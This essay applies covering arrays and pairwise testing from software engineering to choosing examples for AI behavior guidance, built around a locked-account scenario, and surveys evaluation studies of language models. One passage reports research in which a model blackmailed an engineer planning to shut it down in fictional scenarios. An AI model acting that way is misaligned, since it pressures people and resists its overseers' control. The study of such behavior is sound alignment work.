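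An author could reasonably leave the nine cells out of the main grid and write this one example separately. Labeling the cells impossible and forgetting about them would be a mistake, because a one-in-a-million situation comes up about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations.

Automated methods can make the same mistake. Wu and colleagues describe an early proposal to infer constraints from web searches by excluding pairs of terms that rarely appear together. That would be a bad way to choose behavior examples, because unusual combinations are often the ones where a model most needs guidance.

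Exclusions that each seem reasonable can also combine to remove a case nobody meant to lose. Suppose the author also decides that only the workplace helper can act on accounts, and therefore excludes requests for action from the other two deployments. This leaves 54 cells, but none has a parent asking a model to act on a child's account, which was one of the most delicate requests in the set. To catch such gaps, the author can recheck the 54 pairs of levels for any that disappeared without a deliberate decision.

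Ritchey's third type of exclusion, after logical contradictions and practical impossibilities, is normative, which means ruling out a combination because it ought not to happen. He advises using normative exclusions with care and labeling them clearly. They make sense when the combinations are possible plans, since a government can decide not to adopt a plan. In guidance for a model, the combinations are situations that users create. A model should never break into a partner's account, but people will ask it to, and removing those combinations would remove the examples of how to decline.

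Wrongly excluding a possible combination is harder to notice than keeping an impossible one. An impossible combination becomes obvious as soon as someone tries to write the case, but nothing in the finished set shows that a possible one is missing. It is therefore better to keep doubtful combinations and to record a reason for each exclusion, so that someone can check it against real conversations later. One real message that fits an excluded combination is enough to show that the exclusion was wrong, though restoring the combination may then mean repairing the set of examples.

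## Covering every pair or triple with few cases

The locked account example has 81 cells, or 72 if an author excludes those where someone asks the workplace IT helper about a child's account. Both numbers are too large for one topic in a document. Software testers have the same problem, and they usually test only enough cells to include every pair of levels, or every triple, at least once.

Covering every pair or triple makes sense if only a few dimensions at a time affect the answer. For example, a man's reason for wanting to get into an account matters when the account is his partner's, so the examples should combine "partner" with each reason. If the deployment doesn't change how the reason affects the answer, each of those examples can use any deployment, and the author can choose deployments that cover other pairs at the same time.

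A *covering array* is a table in which each row is a case and each column is a dimension. For any *t* columns, every combination of their levels appears in at least one row. The number *t* is the array's *strength*, which is 2 for pairs and 3 for triples. The mathematician Charles Colbourn presents the covering array as a relaxed form of the *orthogonal array*, in which every combination has to appear the same number of times. A covering array can need far fewer rows. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) reports that with 100 dimensions of two levels each, an orthogonal array needs 101 rows and a covering array needs 10.

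### Nine cases for the locked account

To build an array for the locked account, ignore the exclusion for now and number the levels of each dimension from 0 to 2.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The user | The user's child | The user's partner |
| Reason | None | Forgotten password | Worry about safety |
| Deployment | General assistant | Phone maker's chat | Workplace IT helper |
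| Help wanted | Explanation | Steps | Action |

There are nine ways to choose an owner *a* and a reason *b*. For each of them, the array fills in the other two dimensions by the rule

$$(a,\; b,\; a+b,\; a+2b) \pmod 3$$

where "mod 3" means taking the remainder after dividing by 3. This gives the following rows.

| Row | Code | Owner | Reason | Deployment | Help wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
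| 1 | 0000 | User | None | General assistant | Explanation |
| 2 | 0112 | User | Forgotten password | Phone maker | Action |
| 3 | 0221 | User | Safety | Workplace helper | Steps |
| 4 | 1011 | Child | None | Phone maker | Steps |
| 5 | 1120 | Child | Forgotten password | Workplace helper | Explanation |
| 6 | 1202 | Child | Safety | General assistant | Action |
| 7 | 2022 | Partner | None | Workplace helper | Action |
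| 8 | 2101 | Partner | Forgotten password | General assistant | Steps |
| 9 | 2210 | Partner | Safety | Phone maker | Explanation |

Row 6, for instance, could become a case in which a mother thinks a stranger is writing to her son and asks a general assistant to lock his account.

Four dimensions make six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each row contains six, so nine rows can cover all 54 only if no combination repeats. None does, because the levels in any two columns determine *a* and *b*. For example, if the deployment is 2 and the help wanted is 0, then *a* + *b* = 2 and *a* + 2*b* = 0, and the only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, which is row 5.

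Other sets of nine cover far fewer pairs. Cohen and colleagues use the example of a telephone switch that also has four dimensions of three levels. They show that a tester who starts from a default case and changes one dimension at a time covers only 30 of the 54 pairs in nine tests. This method is good for finding out whether a dimension matters, but it never combines two non-default levels. Nine different cells picked at random would cover about 36 pairs on average.

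### Exceptions that depend on three dimensions

There are four ways to choose three of the four dimensions, and each has 27 combinations of levels, so there are 108 triples. Each of the nine rows contains four triples, and none repeats, so the rows cover 36. An exception that depends on a particular combination of three levels therefore has a one-in-three chance of appearing in them.

One missing combination is a man who asks the model to reset his partner's password because she has forgotten it. Row 8 involves a partner's forgotten password, but the user wants only the steps. In row 2 the user has forgotten a password and wants the model to act, but on his own account. In row 7 the user wants the model to act on a partner's account and gives no reason. A reader could study all three rows and still not know whether the partner's forgotten password is enough for the model to act, or whether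 she has to confirm the request herself.

An author who notices this can fix it without adding a row. Swapping two levels throughout a column keeps every pair covered. Serra and colleagues prove this for on-off dimensions, and it also holds for three levels. Swapping "steps" and "action" in the last column turns row 8 into the missing case, but the mother in row 6 then asks for steps instead of action. The table still covers 36 triples, so the swap only changes which ones are included.

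Covering all 108 triples takes 27 rows. That is a third of all the cells and probably too many for a document to include on locked accounts. An author can generate the rows by listing every combination of the first three levels and setting the fourth to *a* + *b* + *c* (mod 3).

### Repairing the set after an exclusion

Row 5 breaks the rule that nobody asks the workplace helper about a child's account. Deleting it removes the excluded pair, but it also removes five legitimate ones:

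- child's account and forgotten password
- child's account and explanation
- forgotten password and workplace helper
- forgotten password and explanation
- workplace helper and explanation

One new row can't restore them all, since some need a child's account and others need the workplace helper. Two rows can:

| Code | Owner | Reason | Deployment | Help wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | Child | Forgotten password | General assistant | Explanation |
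| 0120 | User | Forgotten password | Workplace helper | Explanation |

The first could use the phone maker's chat instead, and the second could concern a partner's account. The set now has ten rows and covers all 53 remaining pairs and 40 of the 102 remaining triples.

No set of nine rows would work. Every owner must appear with all three reasons, so with nine rows each owner gets exactly three. The user's three rows must go to three different deployments, and so must the partner's. The workplace helper then gets only two rows, but it needs three to appear with every reason. Cohen and colleagues also end up with ten tests when they exclude international calls to toll-free numbers from their telephone example.

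So an exclusion that removed nine cells added one example. Other exclusions don't add any. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. One rule forbids a particular combination of operating system, browser and network, which removes two of the 36 cells but no pair. Nine tests still cover every pair.

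An exclusion can even make the set smaller. Suppose a model may or may not have each of five tools, one of which is access to customer records. Covering every pair of on-off settings takes at least six rows. If one of the other tools requires access to the records, the minimum is still six. If two require it, the minimum falls to five, and if three do, it returns to six. Serra and colleagues give an example with the same structure. Each exclusion removes a pair that needed covering, but it also limits how the author can fill the rows, and either effect can be larger.

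For on-off dimensions without exclusions, there is an exact formula. The largest number of dimensions whose pairs *N* rows can cover is

$$k_{\max}(N)=\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}$$

which is 4 for five rows and 10 for six. With exclusions, finding the smallest set becomes NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Serra and colleagues offer an exact method based on integer programming and a faster one that often finds the minimum. For behavior examples, either is probably more than an author needs, since a set with one row too many costs about ten minutes of writing.

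### More dimensions are cheap and more levels are expensive

If the dimensions are in order from the most levels to the fewest, with $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots$, then a covering array of strength *t* without exclusions needs at least

$$N\ge v_1 v_2\cdots v_t$$

rows. The *t* largest dimensions alone have that many combinations, and a row can contain only one of them. The locked account needs at least 3 × 3 = 9 rows for pairs, so the nine-row set is as small as possible.

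If the author splits "child" into "younger child" and "teenager", the owner dimension has four levels and the minimum rises from 9 rows to 12. Adding whole dimensions requires far fewer extra rows. Cohen and colleagues print a 15-row array that covers every pair for 13 dimensions of three levels, so nine more dimensions add only six rows. Ten such dimensions have 59,049 cells, but fifteen examples cover all their pairs and take two and a half hours to write at ten minutes each.

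In general, the number of rows for *n* dimensions with *v* levels each grows roughly in proportion to

$$v^{t}\log n$$

The logarithm comes from a simple argument. Suppose *N* pairs are uncovered. A random row has a 1 in *v*² chance of covering each one, so it covers *N*/*v*² of them on average, and some row must cover at least that many. If the author always picks the best row, each row multiplies the number of uncovered pairs by at most 1 − 1/*v*², and the number falls below one after about *v*² ln *N* rows. Since *N* grows only with the square of the number of dimensions, its logarithm grows slowly. For ten dimensions of three levels, this bound is about 54 rows, but 15 are enough.

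Cohen and colleagues tested two releases of a network monitoring system, and the results show how the number of levels per setting affects the number of tests needed. The first release had 61 settings, 15 of them with four levels, and needed 41 tests. The second had 75 settings, only one of them with four levels, and needed 28 tests.

Higher strength requires many more tests. *IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, used 48 tests to cover every pair of levels across ten dimensions with five levels each, 308 to cover every triple, and 50,920 to cover every combination of six. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises testers to keep each dimension under about ten levels and not to worry about having hundreds of dimensions. Guidance authors need a stricter limit on levels, because covering every pair from just two dimensions with ten levels each takes 100 examples.

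### Building an array one row at a time

The rule that produced the nine rows works only in some cases. Lei (2005) points out in *In-Parameter-Order* that orthogonal arrays require the same number of levels in every dimension and sometimes don't exist. In most real sets, the dimensions have different numbers of levels, so testers use algorithms instead.

AETG, which Cohen and colleagues developed at the telephone research company Bellcore, adds one complete row at a time:

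1. Find the level that appears in the most uncovered pairs and put it in the new row.
2. Put the other dimensions in random order.
3. For each dimension in turn, choose the level that forms the most new pairs with the levels already in the row.
4. Repeat these steps to make 50 candidate rows, and keep the one that covers the most new pairs.
5. Add rows in this way until no pair is left.

For example, suppose the locked-account set contains only row 1, and the algorithm has put "partner" and "general assistant" in the next row. Giving no reason would add one new pair, because row 1 already combines no reason with the general assistant. A forgotten password would add two, so the algorithm chooses it. The algorithm can easily handle exclusions by discarding any candidate that breaks one. Because the order is random, each run can give a different set, and keeping the smallest set from 50 runs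 sometimes reduces the number of rows by 10 to 20 percent.

### Building an array one dimension at a time

IPOG, Lei and colleagues' method, starts with a complete set for a few dimensions and then adds the others one by one. Lei shows how an earlier version for pairs works with two dimensions that have two levels each and one that has three. At the hotel's front desk, these could be whether the writer is on the booking, whether the writer is calm or distressed, and whether the message is about a key, a charge or an emergency.

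The algorithm first lists all four combinations of the first two dimensions. Then, in a step called *horizontal growth*, it adds a subject to each row, always choosing one that covers the most new pairs. The first three rows get "key", "charge" and "emergency". The fourth row, a distressed writer who is not on the booking, gets "key" because it covers two new pairs, while each of the other subjects covers only one.

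Four pairs are still missing, and *vertical growth* adds two rows to cover them.

| Booking | State | Subject | Added by |
|---|---|---|---|
| On it | Calm | Key | Horizontal growth |
| On it | Distressed | Charge | Horizontal growth |
| Not on it | Calm | Emergency | Horizontal growth |
| Not on it | Distressed | Key | Horizontal growth |
| Not on it | Calm | Charge | Vertical growth |
| On it | Distressed | Emergency | Vertical growth |

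Six rows is the minimum here, since 2 × 3 = 6. The fourth row is the case of the frantic husband who wants a key to room 412.

For triples, IPOG starts with all combinations of the first three dimensions and continues in the same way. If a new row needs only some of its entries to cover a missing combination, IPOG leaves the rest blank and fills them in later. On a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 12 inputs, it produced 100 tests for pairs and 400 for triples. Two of the inputs have ten levels and one has four, so fewer tests could not cover every pair or triple.

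IPOG gives the same set every time, and it suits documents that change because it builds the set one dimension at a time. If an author discovers a new dimension after publication, they can keep the existing examples, add one detail to each, and write a few new examples to cover the missing combinations. They do have to judge the old examples again, because the new detail may change the right response.

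NIST's free program ACTS generates covering arrays using IPOG and accepts exclusions. NIST also publishes tables of ready-made arrays.

### Required cases and stronger coverage where it matters

An author usually has some cases that must be in the set. AETG lets a tester supply these as *seed* tests, which it keeps unchanged while it builds the rest of the set around them. A seed can also be partial, so the author could require "partner, forgotten password, action" and leave the deployment blank. The algorithm would then fill in the deployment that covers the most new pairs.

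The same mechanism can give some dimensions stronger coverage than others. Suppose an author has ten dimensions with three levels each, and thinks that the owner, the reason and the help wanted often interact, while the other seven rarely do. The algorithm first lists all 27 combinations of these three, then uses them as partial seeds for a set that covers every pair among all ten. A set of 27 rows can do both. Covering every triple among all ten would take many more rows, since the construction in Lei's slides has 45 for only eight dimensions.

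For behavior guidance, this seems better than choosing one strength for everything. The author should already know which dimensions interact from the single-change test and the disagreements among judges.

### Comparing one set with another

Authors often have a set of examples already and want to know how good it is. Qin and colleagues survey more than ten metrics that testers can calculate from the tests alone. The most direct is *t-way coverage*, the share of all valid combinations of levels of *t* dimensions that appear in at least one case. For the locked account it gives these results:

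| Set | Cases | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default case, then one change at a time | 9 | 56% | 26% |
| Nine random cells, on average | 9 | 67% | 30% |
| Covering array | 9 | 100% | 33% |
| Covering array after the exclusion | 10 | 100% | 39% |

The array covers far more pairs than randomly chosen cases do, but barely more triples. An author who expects exceptions that depend on three dimensions gets little help from a pairwise set and should use seeds or stronger coverage for those dimensions.

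Qin and colleagues calculated the metrics for 295,624 sets of software tests and compared them with how many faults each set found. They conclude that *t*-way coverage is a valid predictor of fault detection. Metrics based on how much the tests differ are generally quicker to compute. One of these uses the share of dimensions on which two tests differ. The nine-row array scores high on this metric because any two of its rows differ in exactly three of the four dimensions.

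That variety makes the array less useful as guidance, because no two rows differ in only one fact. In row 7, the user gives no reason and asks the workplace helper to act on a partner's account. The model should refuse, but a reader can't tell which of these facts led to the refusal. An author may therefore want to pair each of the most important rows with a version that changes only one fact.

The array also doesn't include the right response to each case. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, call a similar problem in software testing the most glaring, because 1,000 test inputs are of little use to someone who doesn't know what the program should do with them. With only ten rows, people can at least discuss each response properly.

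### How many factors it takes to make software fail

The argument for covering pairs depends on how often problems involve only one or two factors. NIST began studying this in 1999. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives an example of a two-factor failure, a microwave oven whose controls fail when the power is on high and the time is set to 20 minutes. Any set of tests that covers every pair of settings would reveal this failure.

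The first study used 15 years of medical device recalls. Later studies used bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, and 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) combines these with two other sources. The percentages below are cumulative.

| System | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Most factors needed |
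|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 5 |
| Collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 5 |

The last row differs from the others because researchers had put the errors into the program deliberately.

One or two factors cause most failures, and three or more cause progressively fewer, a pattern NIST calls the *interaction rule*. No failure in these studies needed more than six factors, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a page last updated in 2025, reports none since. If six is the limit, covering every combination of six levels is almost as good as testing everything. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this "effectively exhaustive", but says it can't guarantee finding every defect.

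The rule gives much weaker support for testing only pairs. Depending on the system, testing pairs would have missed between 3% and 47% of the failures. One medical device failed only if it had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. A pairwise set would probably not include a case with all four conditions.

The way programmers write code may partly explain this. In a sample of 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. In four of the six systems, a smaller share of failures, 53% to 76%, depended on at most two factors. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove the simple errors first, leaving the complicated ones.

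Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail for the researchers to count the factors, and the rest could well include the more complicated failures. The browser and server counts are biased in the other direction, because the researchers assumed a condition was necessary when a report didn't make this clear. Kuhn and colleagues caution that the method may work less well for software whose behavior depends on long sequences of events. These are also all failures of conventional software, so a language model's mistakes may not follow the same rule.

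### Pairwise testing compared with testers' own choices

Even if pairwise tests miss some failures, they could still be better than the tests people would choose themselves. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) reports a comparison on ten projects at six companies. In each project, two small teams tested the same application at the same time. One team chose its tests in the usual way, from the requirements and from likely uses sketched on a whiteboard. The other used a program to generate pairwise tests.

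The pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour on average, and 13% more defects in total. They found everything the other teams found, and in five of the projects they found more. The main benefit was finding roughly the same problems in less time.

Justin Hunter, who co-wrote the article, ran the comparison and later founded a company that sells a pairwise testing tool. The article doesn't describe how he divided the testers into teams, and better testers on one side could account for some of the gap. Still, the pairwise teams did at least as well in all ten projects, which would be surprising if the method made no difference.

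Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to a guidance author's work. They used AETG to test 22 modules that checked users' input for consistency in a Bellcore system. The testers worked from the detailed requirements documents. Other people had already tested the modules, but the new tests revealed further defects, more of them in the requirements documents than in the code. Someone deciding the right answer for an unfamiliar combination of levels can also discover that the guidance gives no answer, or gives two conflicting ones.

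## Whether results from software testing hold for AI behavior

The argument for covering arrays comes from conventional software, where NIST found that most failures involve only a few factors at a time. It also assumes that each dimension has discrete levels, that a program gives the same result every time, and that someone can tell whether the result is right. All of these assumptions hold less well for language models, but some matter more for testing a model than for writing examples, because the right response in an example is written down once and doesn't vary from run to run.

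### The same case can pass and then fail

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small models and ran each request 20 times across four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the decision to refuse, comply or partly comply changed at least once. Even at temperature zero, 5–12% changed, partly because the model that judged the answers was inconsistent.

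A single pass is therefore weak evidence. If a model mishandles a case with probability *p*, the chance that *k* runs reveal the problem at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If the problem has probability *p* = 0.3 of appearing on each run, a tester needs nine runs for at least a 95% chance of seeing it. Running each of the nine locked-account cases nine times takes 81 runs, which is enough to try every cell in the full grid once. A tester who wants to know how often a model fails in a few important cells should repeat those cells, but spreading the runs across the grid may be better when the tester doesn't know where the model fails.

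Runs agreed far less often on some topics than on others. Agreement fell below 16 of the 20 runs for 89% of requests for copyrighted text, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models respond less consistently where the boundary of harm is ambiguous. If so, repeated runs are also an easy way to find topics that need an example.

### Wording as a hidden dimension

A level such as "the user's partner" can appear in a case in many ways, and testers usually try one. To see how much this matters, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They kept the conflicts the same and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault.

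Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as the models changed their verdicts when they saw the same post again. Retelling the events from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The instructions mattered even more. The researchers asked for a verdict before the explanation, asked for it afterwards, or gave no instructions, and a model gave the same verdict all three times in only 35.7% of cases. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) adds that a model can look stable under paraphrase and still change its moral stance when a question contains a negation.

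So one test per cell covers only one wording of that cell. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found most of the flips in morally ambiguous posts, the kind of case that guidance authors look for. An author who tests a model on an example should retell the case a few times, for instance from the partner's side, and check that the answer stays the same.

### Unclear verdicts

A poor answer from an AI is often harder to recognize than a software crash. In *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), ten people at BMW rated 30 answers from an in-car assistant that recommends places to visit. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.62 on relevance and only 0.43 on directness. The model chosen as an automatic judge scored 0.71 on the recommendation task and 0.79 on safety, where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms.

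Larsen used two judges for one of his models, and the share of requests whose decisions changed was 27% with one and 32% with the other. Errors of this size matter most when failures are rare, because false alarms can then outnumber real failures. Disagreement about the verdict can make a case worth including in guidance, but in a test set it is a reason to leave the case out or have people check it.

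### What a pairwise suite misses

The most direct test of pairwise coverage is *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which applied five kinds of image damage, such as blur, and five kinds of text damage, such as typing errors, to 1,500 questions about photographs. Each kind of damage had four strengths, so every question had 20 damaged photos, 20 damaged texts and 400 combinations of the two. Four small models answered all of these versions, producing 2.6 million responses.

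In one case, a model correctly said that a mouse pad was on the left. It still answered correctly when the researchers compressed the photo or changed "side" to "sode" in the question, but when they made both changes, it answered "middle".

Wan and Wang looked at questions that a model had answered correctly both in their original form and with each kind of damage applied alone. Two versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 29% and 26% of these questions wrong under at least one combination of damage, although only about 0.5% of the individual answers were wrong. About 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers ran them again, and a manual check of 71 failures from the study supported 57 as real.

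Because they had all 400 results for each question, they could calculate how many of the vulnerable questions a set of 25 tests would have found:

| How the 25 combinations are chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

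The arrays beat random choice, but some of that lead may come from how the researchers handled duplicates. When an edit changed nothing and so produced a duplicate test, they replaced it with the remaining test that had the strongest damage. Even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer vulnerable questions than running the tests with the strongest damage first.

Testing only at maximum strength also missed failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% and 11% failed at some weaker combination. Each strength uses a separate random edit, so a heavily damaged question doesn't contain all the errors of a lightly damaged one. Similarly, if a guidance document shows only the most extreme version of a request, readers may still not know what to do with a moderate one.

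### How the choice of factors changes the guarantee

The arrays had 25 rows because Wan and Wang treated the kind of image damage, its strength, the kind of text damage, and its strength as four separate factors. They could instead have treated the damaged photo and the damaged text as two factors with 20 levels each. Covering every pair would then have taken all 400 combinations and found every failure.

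Both sets have 100% pairwise coverage. A failure that occurs only when light blur and moderate typing errors are combined involves four factors under the first description and two under the second. A guidance author can therefore use NIST's counts of the factors behind software failures to choose a strength only if the author's dimensions are about as fine-grained as the conditions NIST counted.

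In the locked account example, an author could also merge the owner and the reason into one dimension with nine levels, such as "partner, forgotten password". Pairwise coverage would then take 27 cases instead of 9 and include every triple that contains an owner and a reason. A coverage score therefore means little unless the author also publishes the dimensions.

### Predicting combinations from pairs

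*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) reports a more favorable result for low-order testing. It covers four image tasks and one language task, applying up to four disturbances at once, each at one of six severities, including none. If disturbances act independently, their effects multiply. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time with one disturbance, 80% with a second and 70% with a third, it should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time with all three.

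Arif and colleagues check this by comparing the predictions for pairs with the measured results. When disturbances interact, they train a separate prediction model on the tests with at most two disturbances. With three disturbances, 6³ = 216 tests are possible. They run 91 and predict the other 125. The error was below 7% when averaged over groups of tests, but it reached about 11 percentage points in the group where all three disturbances were severe. They acknowledge that the method can go wrong when three or more disturbances interact in ways that don't show up in pairs, and recommend running a few tests with three or more disturbances if that seems likely.

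These results are compatible with the gaps in *M3-Test* because Arif and colleagues predict a model's average accuracy over thousands of inputs, while Wan and Wang examine which questions fail. A tester can predict from pairs that 0.5% of answers will be wrong and still not know which quarter of the questions those errors will affect. The success of *TESTIFAI* is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a guidance author usually needs to know which situations go wrong.

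Both studies also used disturbances that were meant to leave the right answer unchanged. Guidance authors choose dimensions because those dimensions change the right answer, so neither study tests the main use of covering arrays for behavior examples.

### Covering combinations of four in language models

Sorokin and colleagues tested language models with features that are closer to the dimensions a guidance author would use. Their safety test varied the harmful topic, politeness, slang, persuasion and spelling errors, among other features. They compared random tests, tests that covered combinations of four features, and a guided search that repeatedly recombined the features of the tests that produced the worst answers.

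On six models, the four-way tests found about as many failures as the random ones. The guided search produced failures at 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative, but its failures were often more alike. On DeepSeek-V3, it covered 79% of the clusters of similar failures, compared with 88% for the four-way tests and 89% for the random ones. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were rarer, it covered 98% and the others covered 96%.

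Four-way and random tests probably tied because each run had about 1,000 tests. If every feature has five levels, 1,000 random tests cover practically every pair and triple and about 80% of all combinations of four, which leaves little for a covering array to add. A covering array's advantage should be largest for sets of ten or twenty cases, the size guidance authors care about, but this experiment doesn't measure the advantage at that size.

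Guided search would also be a poor way to choose a whole set of examples, because it concentrates on whatever the current model does badly, but it is better for finding a few cases to add. Wan and Wang's result suggests that failures are worth recording too, since the combinations that made one model fail were good predictors of what would make another fail.

### Coverage inside the network

Some researchers measure coverage inside the model instead. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates, by analogy with the share of a program's lines that tests execute. Guo, Tao and colleagues reviewed 89 studies of such methods in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). They say the methods assume that exploring more of a model's behavior makes errors more likely to appear, and they list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as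 an open problem.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. It compared alterations to ordinary inputs that caused errors with alterations that were harmless. The inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage, so coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. Coverage was better at measuring variety, and in 30 of 33 setups it correctly reflected how evenly a test set was spread over categories.

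For ordinary software, Qin and colleagues did find that *t*-way coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests finds. The choice of what to cover seems to explain much of the difference. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) tested code that language models had written from a description. Tests that aimed to cover the requirements in the description found over 30% more faults than tests that aimed to cover the code. This mildly supports measuring a set of examples by the clauses and situations it covers, which people can read and argue about.

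### Why a covered cell may teach nothing

All of this evidence concerns tests, where a case covers a cell if it would expose a failure there, whether or not the model learns anything. An example in guidance covers a cell only if the reader or model draws the right lesson from it and applies that lesson to other cases.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the difference. The researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. They trained copies of the model on different material and measured how often each one misbehaved.

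| Training material | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | 1% |
| A small set of chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 1% |

By a software tester's standards, the 10,000 scenarios cover this kind of situation thoroughly, yet training on them removed only about a third of the misbehavior. The advice chats don't cover it at all, because in them a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, while in the test the model itself has to act. Yet training on the advice chats worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice chats also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behavior.

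Kutasov and colleagues then removed steps from the process that produced the advice chats. Skipping the revision of the users' questions raised misbehavior to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Skipping the revision of the responses raised it to 19%. In that step, Claude reread the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. If the same holds for examples in a document, authors should spend more time on the response and its explanation than on revising the case.

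The team also took chat exercises about harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and made the developer's instructions more varied. Models trained with these changes improved faster on the blackmail-type scenarios. This is a point in favor of covering arrays, because they vary the deployment and other apparently minor dimensions without adding cases.

Training changes a model's parameters using thousands of transcripts, and a document with fifty examples might work differently, especially for human readers. The responses with reasons may also have been better in other ways. But the gap between 15% and 3% is large, and the success of advice chats is hard to explain if a model learns only about the cells it has seen.

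A model can also learn the wrong thing from examples. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that a model given demonstrations to follow called 32 of 587 fairly clear moral scenarios irresolvable, up from 5 without them. The model also accepted the user's framing more often. A document that contains only agonizing cases might likewise make a model hesitate over easy ones.

### The objection from holistic judgment

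Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, would reject the idea of assembling verdicts from pairs. They argue that a fact that counts in favor of an action in one case can count against it in another, depending on everything else, so a good judge weighs all the circumstances together.

Suppose a man asks a bank's assistant for help. The account is his mother's, she has dementia, and he wants to move her savings into his own account. Any two of these facts can be harmless:

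- His mother is well and has asked him to move the money, so the assistant can give the steps for her to authorize the transfer.
- His mother has dementia and he only wants a reminder for her electricity bill, so the assistant can set one.
- He mentions her dementia while moving his own savings, so the assistant can simply help.

When all three facts are present, the assistant should ask whether he has legal authority before explaining anything. A set that covers every pair of facts could include the three harmless cases and leave out the dangerous one.

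This doesn't yet prove that the facts interact in some irreducible way. Suppose each fact adds one point of concern, and the assistant should ask about authority only at three points:

$$c = x_1+x_2+x_3,\qquad \text{ask if } c\ge 3$$

The facts in this example combine by simple addition, but the verdicts on the pairs are all "help", so a reader can't work out the threshold from them. A reader who knows only the verdicts would probably get the fourth case wrong, but could get it right if they also knew why each fact is a little worrying. This may be partly why explanations helped in Anthropic's experiments.

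Particularists can answer that there is always another fact that could change the verdict. If a court has appointed the man to manage his mother's money, the transfer might be fine, but not if the court has ordered him to keep her money in a separate account. No list of dimensions includes every fact of this kind.

The best reply is that most guidance depends on a few facts, and that guidance writers can often choose dimensions that express them. The dementia, the transfer and the court's decisions matter here largely because they affect whether he has authority to move the money. A single dimension with the levels "authorized", "not authorized" and "unclear" therefore captures most of what matters about them. Someone still has to judge which level applies, and that judgment may be holistic. But the guidance can describe how to make it, and the examples can concentrate on what the AI should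 do at each level.

Research on how models work gives this reply some support. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) finds that a model's output depends mostly on a limited number of interactions, each among a few parts of the input. *ProxySPEX* (2025) finds that when many parts of an input interact strongly, smaller groups of the same parts usually do too. If people's judgments have the same structure, authors could look for important triples by adding a third fact to pairs that already make judges uneasy. But these papers describe how models reach their outputs, while particularists make a claim about which answer is right.

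### An experiment that could settle it

The dispute is partly empirical, and *TESTIFAI* suggests how to test it. Take the locked account and choose one cell as the default. The number of cells that differ from it in exactly *k* dimensions is

$$\binom{4}{k}2^k$$

which gives 1, 8, 24, 32 and 16 cells for *k* from 0 to 4. Several people would judge all 81 cells, and some would judge them twice. A researcher would then use the 33 cells with at most two changes to predict the verdicts on the other 48. If the predictions were wrong about as often as judges disagreed with their own earlier answers, pairs would be enough for this topic. If they were wrong much more often, the author would need triples or better dimensions.

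A second round would add to each case one realistic fact from outside the four dimensions, such as a court order. Particularists would expect many verdicts to flip, while defenders of short guidance would expect few to.

Neither round would show whether a model learns from the examples. To test that, researchers would give a model the same principles with different sets of ten examples, some sets taken from a covering array and others chosen by an experienced author, both with and without explanations. They would then test the model repeatedly, in several wordings, on cells that no example covers. None of the studies above did this. If the array's examples produced no better answers than the author's, high pairwise coverage would be a poor reason to prefer them.

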